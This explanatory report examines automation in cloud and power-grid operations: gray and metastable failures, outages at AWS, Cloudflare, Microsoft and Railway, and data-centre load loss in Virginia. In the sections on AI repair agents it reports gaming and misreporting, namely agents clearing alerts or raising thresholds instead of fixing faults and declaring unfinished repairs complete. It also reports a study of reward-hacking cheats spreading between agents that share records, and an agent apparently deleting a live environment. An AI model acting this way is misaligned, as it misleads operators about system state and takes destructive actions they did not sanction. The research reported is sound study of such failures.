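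Error rates also depend on which step researchers measure. In the altimeter failure that Casner and colleagues staged, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, 13 diagnosed it, 11 checked other instruments and four stayed within 300 feet of their altitude. If the researchers had recorded only whether the pilots noticed, they would have found no errors.

Hours of manual operation are easier to record, but they measure practice, which is only a rough guide to ability. Eleven of those pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, but only two also switched off the guidance display, and none practised navigating by beacon. A single total of manual hours would have hidden which skills went unpractised, so the records should cover each task separately. For a cloud engineer, one useful figure would be the time since they last traced a fault without an AI agent.

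### Can training and better displays preserve skill?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. A basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so they also have to teach general ways of solving problems.

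Pilots who said that their regular training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots in the three staged cockpit failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse little beyond a few familiar failures. Written procedures can also omit unfamiliar failures. In Amazon's outage of October 2025, for example, engineers had no established recovery procedure for one overloaded subsystem.

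Rotation would give people practice on real faults. In the example at the start of this section, managers could send 50 low-risk faults a year to the operators instead of letting the software correct them. Each of the 20 operators would then handle about three faults a year instead of one every two years. Those 50 repairs would take longer, and easy faults might not prepare anyone for hard ones, but rotation would do little harm.

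Better displays can help operators know the system's current state, which earlier training can't teach them. But Bainbridge wondered whether people learn less about a process when a display is so clear that they barely have to think. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, argues that few of the usual remedies would work without people's ability to vary what they do. Drills that reward operators only for following the steps could discourage that variation.

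Training can probably preserve manual skill and the ability to deal with foreseeable faults, but the case that it prepares operators for unfamiliar faults is weaker. Training also competes with other spending, and managers who see only ten faults a year may find it easy to cut.

### Does better AI make takeover unnecessary?

A system could become safer even as its operators lose much of their skill, if they have to take over far less often. Suppose operators have to take over ten times a year and fail one time in ten, so one takeover fails each year. If better AI then reduces takeovers to one every ten years, but the operators are so out of practice that they fail half the time, one takeover fails every 20 years.

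Human skill was never much protection against very fast failures. Bainbridge accepted that designers need a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, and that if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. As AI agents get better at diagnosis, the same reasoning could extend to failures that take minutes or hours.

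This argument makes skill loss alone a poor reason to reject automation, but it depends on how much harm the remaining failures do. In the example, failed takeovers became 20 times rarer, so the benefit disappears if each one does more than 20 times as much harm. That could happen if the AI handles every local fault and people have to take over only during region-wide ones.

An AI agent may also be unavailable when operators need it most, for example if it runs on the same cloud service it is supposed to repair. Some systems can shut down safely instead of handing control to a person, but shutting down a power grid causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. A company that no longer wants to rely on human takeover therefore needs another fallback that works when the main AI does not. It can test that fallback as it would test people, by disabling the AI without warning in a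 simulator.

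## How do self-repairing cloud services hide partial failures?

A large cloud service runs on thousands of machines, and a few of them are usually broken. Software handles routine faults in four main ways:

- A *health check* asks each server at regular intervals whether it is working. Engineers call the server's regular reply a heartbeat.
- A *retry* sends a request again if the first attempt fails or gets no answer in time.
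- *Failover* moves work from a failed server to a standby.
- *Automatic replacement* restarts a failed program or server, or starts a new copy elsewhere.

These mechanisms usually follow fixed rules rather than a learned model. They work well when a server stops completely, but less well when it keeps running and does its job badly.

### When the health check passes

A *gray failure* is a partial failure that affects the people or programs using a component but that the component's health checks do not detect. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) proposed this definition in *Gray Failure* after studying incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

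One of their cases involves virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. A driver bug could cut off a virtual machine, and the customer's application running on it, from the network. The heartbeat still arrived because it didn't use the broken connection. The virtual machine passed it to a helper program on the same physical server, which forwarded it to Azure's central manager. The manager therefore classified the machine as healthy and did nothing until a customer reported the problem. In one incident, the manager registered the machine as down only when the customer rebooted it.

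Restarts can hide a partial failure too. One Azure storage server was very short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that decided where to store data. The program kept sending data to the server until it crashed. A reboot made the server look healthy again, so the program sent more data and the server crashed again. Eventually a failure detector took it out of service, which put more pressure on the remaining servers. They began to fail in the same way, and the failures cascaded. The reboots had masked the problem by repeatedly clearing the visible fault, while the automatic removals used up the system's capacity.

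Extra equipment doesn't always help, because adding network switches makes it more likely that at least one of them silently drops some messages. Suppose a request needs answers from 20 servers, and each message passes through one of four switches at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch at least once is 1 − (3/4)²⁰, or 99.7%, so a single faulty switch can delay nearly every request. The network would route around a switch that had crashed, but it keeps using one that appears to work.

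The Azure researchers say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. They base this on their own experience and give no count.

### The backup that has already failed

A standby server can fail without harming anyone, because nobody is using it yet. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ = 0.1 a year, or about once a decade. Only a test reveals the failure, and engineers then repair it immediately. The probability that the standby has failed by time t after its last test is:

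1 − e^(−λt)

If the tests are T years apart, the average of this probability over the whole interval is:

U = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

U is the share of time the standby is unavailable. When λT is small, U is close to λT/2, because a standby that fails between two tests stays down for an average of half the interval.

With monthly tests, T = 1/12 and λT = 0.0083, so U is about 0.4%. If nobody tests the standby for five years, λT = 0.5 and e^(−0.5) = 0.607, so U is 1 − 0.393/0.5, or about 21%. At the end of the fifth year, the chance that the standby is dead is 39%.

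A company with 100 such standbys would have about 21 dead ones on average over the five years, and its fault log might show none of them. Failover can also leave a service without a backup, with no change that users would notice, if it moves work to the standby and nobody repairs the original server.

Regular tests are a small burden compared with this risk, but they have to be realistic. Suppose a monthly test confirms only that the standby switches on and misses a fifth of possible failures. If those failures build up for five years at a rate of 0.02 a year, the standby's average unavailability is about 5%, roughly 12 times what the company would expect from monthly testing.

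### How retries turn a fault into an overload

Retries help when a fault is brief, but they can multiply calls when it lasts. Suppose a user's request passes through three layers of software on its way to a database, and each layer retries a failed call up to three times, for four attempts in total. If every attempt fails, the first layer calls the second four times, the second calls the third 16 times, and the third calls the database 64 times.

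This worst case is rare in normal operation. If database calls fail at random, the number of calls grows slowly at first:

| Database calls that fail | Average database calls per user request | User requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | almost none |
| 50% | 2 | almost none |
| 90% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 64 | 100% |

In the third row, 99.9% of users get an answer even though nine in ten database calls fail and the database receives ten times its normal traffic. Managers who looked only at the errors that reach users would think the service was excellent. Real failures tend to cluster and users don't wait forever, so managers would probably notice the problem sooner than the table suggests.

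The extra traffic is most dangerous when the database is failing because it is overloaded. Retries then add to the overload, which causes more failures and more retries. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for this kind of overload, which sustains itself after its trigger has gone.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a metastable failure. Clients send 30 requests per time step to a server that can handle 35, and they resend an unanswered request every four steps. The server catches up after a small surge in demand but never after a larger one. By a rough calculation, 20 overdue requests produce five retries per step, which use all the server's spare capacity. With more than 20, the queue keeps growing even after demand returns to normal,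 and much of the server's work is on requests it has already answered. In a blog post, Brooker (2021) calls such states "down but up".

The clients' retries and the server's replies are each sensible on their own, but together they cause the failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the failure disappeared when clients waited longer after each failed attempt, but they prefer having the server handle new requests before retries because this avoids the extra delay.

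Companies often accept this kind of vulnerability in return for efficiency. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. A database can handle 300 requests a second. Its owner adds a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, and then lets traffic grow to 3,000 requests a second. The cache makes the service faster and cheaper on ordinary days, but if it fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

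The same researchers found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, 21 of them in public incident reports and one from inside Twitter. According to slides by Huang (2022), the team searched more than 600 reports, so metastable failures were a small minority. But they were often severe, and caused at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. The metastable failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. Retries sustained over half of them. Some reports were vague, so the researchers had to judge which failures to include.

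Bronson and colleagues describe these failures as outliers because "nothing in the past points to their possibility". If that is right, a history of few faults is poor evidence that a service is safe from them. Engineers may still be able to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, using the models and simulators that Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*.

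### Do AI agents repair the cause?

Unlike fixed rules, AI agents can investigate and choose responses to faults that no engineer foresaw. But an agent may learn, or receive instructions, to pursue the wrong goal.

If the payment program that slowly fills its memory fails every other day, an agent that restarts it each time closes about 180 tickets a year, with an average resolution time of two minutes. An engineer who spends five hours removing the faulty code closes one ticket in 300 minutes. The agent looks 150 times faster, although its restarts add up to six hours of disruption a year and the fault is still there. The agent could also close tickets without repairing anything by raising the alert threshold, so that the alarm goes off only when memory is almost full.

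Tests of AI agents can also count a cleared alert as a repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple loop of restarts could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark by clearing the alert and leaving the defect in place. The SREGym benchmark checks the state of the running system instead. Agents tested on it repaired between 40% and 79% of its faults, depending on the agent, the model and the amount of background noise.

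Agents that misdiagnosed a fault still fixed it 22–62% of the time, either by trying again or by applying a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom. When a remedy works by luck, the service recovers, but the incident record may give the wrong cause. The agents also struggled with metastable failures, and none identified both of the interacting causes. When a disk produced occasional read errors, the agents blamed the application.

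Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Incident-Arena*. They measured the service under continuing traffic, then restarted it or repeated the fault's trigger to see whether the repair held. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its trials. Together, the ten models failed 1,948 of 3,000 trials. In 782 of these failures, the repair didn't last. In 756, including some of the same ones, the agent declared success while the service was still performing badly. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair 595 times, and declared the job complete in 549 of those cases.

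In a small side experiment, a hidden process kept breaking the database, about once a second. The agent reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 attempts, each time after a test happened to succeed before the fault returned. An intermittent gray failure could mislead an agent in the same way.

Few of the agents seem to have cheated on the test. Four AI judges assessed the same trials and put between 0% and 3.2% of them in the most serious category of cheating, although they often disagreed about milder cases. Most of the failures look like honest mistakes about when to stop. A company could reduce such failures by checking repairs again later, whatever the agent was trying to do.

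Agents did much worse when faults overlapped. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour and removed each one after four to twelve minutes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second. Some agents left users worse off than if they had done nothing. The schedule was deliberately harsh and the models were relatively cheap, so these figures are a poor guide to how a frontier model would do in an ordinary hour. They are more relevant to a large outage, when many things break at once.

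### Can bad repairs spread between agents?

Companies may run many agents that share notes and records of past work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such groups, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade.

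Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that an automatic checker had accepted a teammate's cheat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

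Vaid tested only programming problems, not live infrastructure, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over a new problem with only the previous agent's notes.

Even so, incident response can rely on a similarly faulty test if a company's software marks a ticket "resolved" as soon as the alert clears. Other agents could then find the restart in the shared record and copy it. The experiments make this plausible but don't show how often it would happen.

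### The case for automatic repair logs

One clear advantage of automated repair is that software can record everything it does, whereas a technician who restarts a server at three in the morning may write nothing down. Tian and colleagues recorded every alert, agent report and action, along with the service's performance, and calculated all their scores from those records. A company could do the same with its own agents. In the payment example, 180 restarts of one program would be hard to miss in a log sorted by cause.

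Combined records can also reveal faults that no single component detects. In the Azure storage failure, virtual machines began to report more storage errors before the storage system detected a fault. Someone comparing the two sets of records might have prevented the cascade. Azure's engineers have traced many other gray failures by pooling reports from different machines.

Automatic repair doesn't have to hide faults, and a well-logged service may be easier to understand than one that people repair by hand. But someone has to read the logs, or write a program to read them, and have the authority to get the cause fixed. Reading the logs takes judgement, because most small faults are harmless and an alert for each one would overwhelm the staff.

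The log can also be wrong or incomplete. An agent that mistakes a partial repair for a full one will record it as complete, so the company needs to check the repair separately, under real traffic and after a restart. An idle standby may fail without leaving a log entry, and the company will then find out only by testing it.

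## When has automation made an outage worse?

Automation can make an outage worse by starting the fault, spreading it, blocking the repair, or taking working equipment out of service. All four happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, during an outage of about 14 and a half hours in October 2025. The times below are Pacific and come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

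### How Amazon's software deleted its own address record

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them constantly as it adds machines or machines fail. This is too much work to do by hand.

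A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three programs called Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect. Each Enactor checked only once, before it started applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor ran so slowly that its check went out of date. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

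1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99, and then gets stuck retrying several updates.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia and replaces plan 150 with plan 100.
4. Enactor B's clean-up routine deletes plans much older than 150. These include plan 100, which is now in use.

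At 11:48 pm the address record became empty, so programs could no longer find the database. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying later plans, so the software that normally repaired such records couldn't repair this one. AWS ran several Enactors for reliability, but the fault could occur only if at least two were running.

Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25. Customers could reconnect by 2:40, once their computers had discarded saved copies of the empty record.

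### Why recovery took nearly 12 more hours

Meanwhile, the DynamoDB failure had disabled part of EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and checks it every few minutes. Only servers with a lease can start new virtual machines. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to run out during the night. Virtual machines already running kept working normally.

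When the database recovered, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It resembles the metastable failures described earlier, because the overload continued after the database outage that triggered it had ended.

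Suppose the program can complete 1,000 renewals a minute and an attempt expires after ten minutes. If it works on 50,000 at once, each takes about 50 minutes, so every attempt expires. If it handles 5,000 at a time, each batch takes five minutes and all 50,000 succeed within 50 minutes.

AWS's engineers had no established recovery procedure and tried several other measures before doing something similar. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting selected management servers, which cleared the queues. Every physical server had a lease again by 5:28.

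New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, began using some of these machines before their settings arrived. Its checks then failed even when the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. This was the reverse of a gray failure, in which a faulty machine passes its check.

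Equipment dropped out of service after each failed check and returned after the next successful one. This switching created extra work that slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity. Some customers no longer had enough servers for their traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. Engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors.

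Other automatic repairs failed because they relied on parts of AWS that weren't working. Redshift, a data-analysis service, began replacing servers whose credentials had expired, but the replacements couldn't start, and some customers' databases stayed stuck mid-replacement until early on 21 October. AWS's support site switched to another region as designed, but a program that held account information then returned invalid data. The site could bypass that program only if it failed to respond, so customers could not open support cases.

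AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect and add protection against incorrect plans. It also promised to test the lease recovery process and add controls that slow incoming work as a queue grows. Another change limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

### Small changes with a wide reach

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many of the world's websites. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot, and the model needs a file listing about 60 traits of a request. Software rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to Cloudflare's whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

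On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in a file listing the traits that Cloudflare's bot-detection system uses. The duplicates pushed the file past its limit of 200 traits, and the software that routes traffic crashed. Cloudflare (2025) called this its worst outage since 2019. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the remaining problems ended at 17:06.

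The automatic updates also made the fault harder to diagnose. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some runs produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. They finally stopped the updates and inserted an old file by hand.

Customers on an older version of the routing software saw no crash, but the model gave all their visitors a score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away real people. The model didn't cause the outage, but Cloudflare distributed the file so quickly because it needed to keep the model current.

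Two later Cloudflare incidents began in the automation. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes one, which started with an attempt to stop a router in Miami from advertising routes to a data centre in Bogotá. The automation deleted the Bogotá entry from several rules, which then matched every internal route for IPv6, the newer type of internet address. The router advertised those routes to other networks, which sent it traffic it wasn't meant to carry. At the peak, its filters discarded about 12 gigabits of that traffic per second. A network operator reversed the change by hand after 25 minutes and paused the automation to prevent a repeat.

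In February 2026, a clean-up program at Cloudflare misread an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses, roughly a quarter of those that customers had brought to the company, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). The disruption lasted six hours. Blank fields in a policy also set off Google Cloud's outage of June 2025, so empty or missing values seem to be a recurring danger. Automation is safer if it treats an empty instruction as an error and stops.

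### A suspended account

Railway hosts software for other companies and rents some of its machines from Google Cloud. At about 22:20 UTC on 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's account, along with many others. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes what followed from Railway's side. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had not publicly explained the suspension.

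Google restored access to the account within about ten minutes, but the outage lasted roughly eight hours because disks, servers and network connections each had to recover separately. Railway also ran customers' programs on AWS and on its own hardware. Those programs and the machines they ran on kept working, but the software that directed visitors to them got its routes from machines at Google. When its saved copies of the routes began to expire at 22:35, the programs became unreachable.

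Railway had tested this routing system and found that it could survive losing several machines, but the test didn't cover losing the account they all belonged to. If the system had kept using expired routes until new ones arrived, many programs would probably have stayed reachable, though some visitors might have been sent to the wrong place.

Automation at a third company, GitHub, then slowed Railway's recovery. Railway's systems sent so many requests to GitHub, which stores software code, that GitHub began to limit them. The limits protect GitHub's other users, but they also kept some users from logging in and kept Railway from building new versions of customers' programs.

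### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

A larger outage of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office service, began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026. It lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), and left millions of people without email.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made network gateway servers stop responding under certain loads. Three ordinary conditions exposed it: some servers were out for planned maintenance, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its daily peak. As servers failed, the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones.

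This normally keeps a service running, but every remaining server then became more likely to hit the same defect. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, which Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes in detail, nearly 14% of capacity was missing before the outage. Each remaining server would therefore have carried about 16% more load than usual (1/0.86). Within two hours, more than 80% of servers had stopped responding, so the same traffic would have put at least five times the normal load on each server still running. Servers that engineers returned to service failed again as soon as traffic arrived.

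Of these outages, Microsoft's comes closest to masking. About 15 hours before it, Teams had a problem and failed over to the gateways that also served email. The failover was meant to protect Teams users from disruption, but it used up spare capacity that email users would need. The defective update had also run worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble, so there were no earlier faults to reveal the danger. Microsoft says the extra load would have been harmless without the defect, which makes the defect the main cause and the failover a contributor.

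### Did an AI agent cause an Amazon outage?

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour disruption at AWS the previous December. The four people said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro determined that the best solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval. Several also described an earlier disruption involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

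Amazon rejected this account. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

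Amazon's explanation and the employees' account could both be true. Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, and the employees explain why it happened. The agent may have made a bad decision that tighter permissions would have stopped. Outsiders can't tell whether an engineer working alone would have made the same choice. Mandatory review would help in either case.

A second dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes press reports that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before a meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from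 an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called the cause user error and said that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

### What the automation did in each case

| Outage | What automation did | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Started the fault, spread it, blocked repair and removed working capacity | None described |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Spread a bad file and confused the diagnosis | The file served a learned model, which did not cause the fault |
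| AWS, December 2025 | Started the fault, according to employees | Yes, an AI agent, but Amazon denies that AI was the cause |
| Cloudflare, January 2026 | Started the fault | None described |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Started the fault | None described |
| Railway, May 2026 | Started the fault, cut off working servers and slowed repair | Unknown for Google's suspension system |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Spread the fault | None described |

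Nearly all the evidence here concerns conventional software, because only the disputed December incident involved an AI agent changing a live system. AI agents could amplify faults in the same ways if they have similar permissions and act as quickly, but these outages don't show whether AI agents amplify faults more often than ordinary automation or human engineers.

Apart from Microsoft's outage, the cases are also weak evidence that automation masks growing fragility. They show automation turning small faults into large ones, but the companies don't say in their reports whether visible faults had been falling beforehand.

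### Limiting what automation can do

AWS's limit on removing capacity is a good example of a general remedy, which is to assume that automation will sometimes be wrong and restrict how much damage a wrong decision can do.

Suppose a service spreads traffic evenly across 12 servers. Each server can handle 100 requests a second and, when overloaded, turns away only the excess. At 900 requests a second, the service needs nine servers and can spare three. The table compares automation that removes every server failing a health check with automation that removes at most three.

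| Traffic per second | Six servers fail their checks | Failed requests, no limit | Failed requests, limit of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | All six are healthy | 300 | 0 |
| 900 | All six are broken | 300 | 300 |
| 600 | All six are healthy | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | All six are broken | 0 | 200 |

At busy times the limit prevents harm when the checks are wrong and costs nothing when they are right. At quiet times it can keep broken servers in use unnecessarily. A better limit would follow the traffic. If n is the number of servers, c the capacity of each and L the current traffic, the number that the service can spare is:

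m = n − L/c

This gives three servers at the busy time and six at the quiet time. A limit that changed this way would match the better result in every row. Real servers often slow down or crash when overloaded, which strengthens the case for a limit.

Limits can also apply to changes. A program could require a person's approval before withdrawing more than 1% of a network's addresses, or block the deletion of any record in use. The second rule would probably have prevented AWS's empty address record. Cloudflare has since completed a programme called "Fail Small", which it says introduced safer ways to change its configuration.

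Releasing changes gradually protects less well against defects that appear only in rare conditions. Microsoft spread its defective update over several weeks and saw no problems, partly because its load tests used older, weaker machines that were less prone to the fault. A safety check can also receive bad information. Messageware, a software vendor, writes that in another Microsoft outage in 2026, a bug elsewhere in the automation corrupted the check's input. Such a check should compare a proposed change with what the engineer originally asked for.

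Cloudflare sends out bot data quickly because attackers adapt quickly, so requiring a person to approve each update would leave websites exposed for longer. Automatically testing updates on a few machines first might take only a minute or two, and would have caught a file that immediately crashed the software.

### Why these outages can't give a rate

Outages that automation prevents rarely make the news. Suppose automation prevents 100 outages a year at one company and only one at another, but makes two other faults much worse at each. The public sees two bad outages at both companies, although the first gains far more from its automation.

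The same incident reports also include cases where automation helped. Cloudflare's automated tests detected its November failure within about three minutes. During AWS's outage, customers who kept automatic copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. Neither case would have attracted much attention if the larger failure had not occurred.

Published accounts are also a poor sample of outages. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine that made the news in one week of November 2026. Hochstein could find no details of what had failed in those at Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott. Companies such as AWS and Cloudflare publish much more, so their automation features heavily in any collection of cases, including this one.

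A small incident can get far more attention when it is linked to AI. The December disruption affected one cost-tracking service, yet according to GeekWire the story spent seven hours at the top of the technology news site Techmeme. Companies that sell AI tools have a reason to play down AI's role, so public accounts may understate it as well as overstate it. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has released no data that would let outsiders check this.

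## Can equipment that protects each site endanger the whole grid?

Protective equipment can cause trouble on a power grid even when it works as its owners intended, because equipment at many sites reacts to the same event in the same way. This differs from most of the cloud outages, in which some automation had a defect or acted on bad information.

This has happened three times since July 2024 in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Dominion Energy runs the power lines there, and PJM, which operates the largest grid in the United States, balances supply and demand. The equipment that reacted was conventional and followed fixed settings rather than using AI, but these events show how automatic responses can become correlated.

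### Why data centres leave the grid

When something short-circuits a power line, voltage drops across the surrounding area until automatic switches disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Computers and their cooling equipment are sensitive to these dips, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPS). A UPS instantly provides power from a battery or a spinning flywheel, and lasts long enough for a backup generator to start.

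After most faults the voltage recovers almost at once. *Ride-through* is the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance like this. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes three common ways in which data centres respond:

- Battery systems normally return the computers to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers.
- Flywheel systems start a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch the site back by hand.
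- Some sites count dips. After three in one minute, typically, they move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them.

If many sites disconnect at once, power stations briefly produce more power than customers use, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 cycles a second (60 Hz).

Voltage rises for a different reason. A high-voltage line has one electrical effect that raises voltage and another that lowers it. According to EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, the raising effect stays nearly constant, while the lowering effect grows with the square of the current. If the two cancel out at full load, halving the current cuts the lowering effect to a quarter, and the voltage rises. Engineers describe this balance in terms of *reactive power*, which raises the voltage when equipment produces it and lowers the voltage when equipment absorbs it.

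### Three dips in a minute

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Dominion's area, causing a voltage dip. Because many line faults are temporary, automatic switches reconnect a line after a fault. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another dip. The switches reconnected the line three times at each end, the first time at both ends together. Including the one from the initial fault, there were six dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and voltage in the affected area fell to 25–40% of normal.

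At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of data-centre demand left the grid and didn't return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW. NERC attributes most of it to the way the reconnection attempts interacted with the dip counters. Both systems worked as designed, but nobody had coordinated them. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that about 60 separate connections lost load, none larger than 85 MW.

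Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitors, which produce reactive power. The grid was unharmed, but its operators, who had long planned for a large power station to fail suddenly, had not anticipated so many customers disconnecting at once.

### A larger repeat

A second event followed on 17 February 2025. PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, while *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* gives 1,800 MW. In *Utility Perspective of Large Digital Loads*, Rice, a Dominion engineer, links recent events of this kind to faults on 230 kV lines and says operators had to correct the voltage spikes by hand.

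The third event was much larger. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on another 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had overheated a joint. About 3,800 MW of demand, nearly 4% of PJM's total, moved to backup power. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors recorded the voltage disturbance from Washington to Chicago.

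| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | about 1,500 MW | about 3,800 MW |
| Length of each fault | 42–66 milliseconds | 2–3 cycles (33–50 milliseconds) |
| Reconnection attempts, in seconds after the first fault | 0.5, 16, 21, 76, 82 | almost at once, 16, 21, 76, 81 |
| Peak frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Effect of high voltage | Operators had to lower it | A second wave of data centres left |
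| Return of demand | Most took hours | Within 30 minutes |

The 2026 figures are joint preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, presented in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). The reconnection times are almost identical in the two events, so Dominion had apparently kept the old schedule on this line after NERC advised utilities in January 2025 to consider the risk of losing load when setting these times. The first wave of load, 2,970 MW, disconnected just after the fourth dip, which suggests that dip counters triggered the disconnection again. PJM and Dominion have so far blamed only poor ride-through in general.

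A second wave of sites, drawing 1,099 MW, disconnected 67 seconds after the first. PJM says they disconnected because the first wave had caused high voltage. The last voltage dips may also have contributed, since the sites disconnected ten seconds after the final reconnection attempt. If PJM is right, disconnections had begun to cause further disconnections, because each one reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage for the remaining sites.

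The event did not escalate further. Some capacitors disconnected automatically, operators switched others by hand, and PJM cut generation. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in about nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. In August it reported no significant effect on reliability. In November, when it was asking federal regulators to approve ride-through rules, it described the same event as a serious threat to the grid (PJM, 2026). Both descriptions seem fair for a near miss, although PJM had more reason in November to stress the danger.

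### What had changed since 2024?

By January 2025, NERC had publicly described the dip counters and advised grid companies to obtain models of how large customers respond to faults, study how much load one fault could remove, and watch for such losses. In March 2025, it was still trying to make the industry aware of what it called the "3 strikes you're out" approach, and had not decided whether its standards should cover data centres (NERC, 2025).

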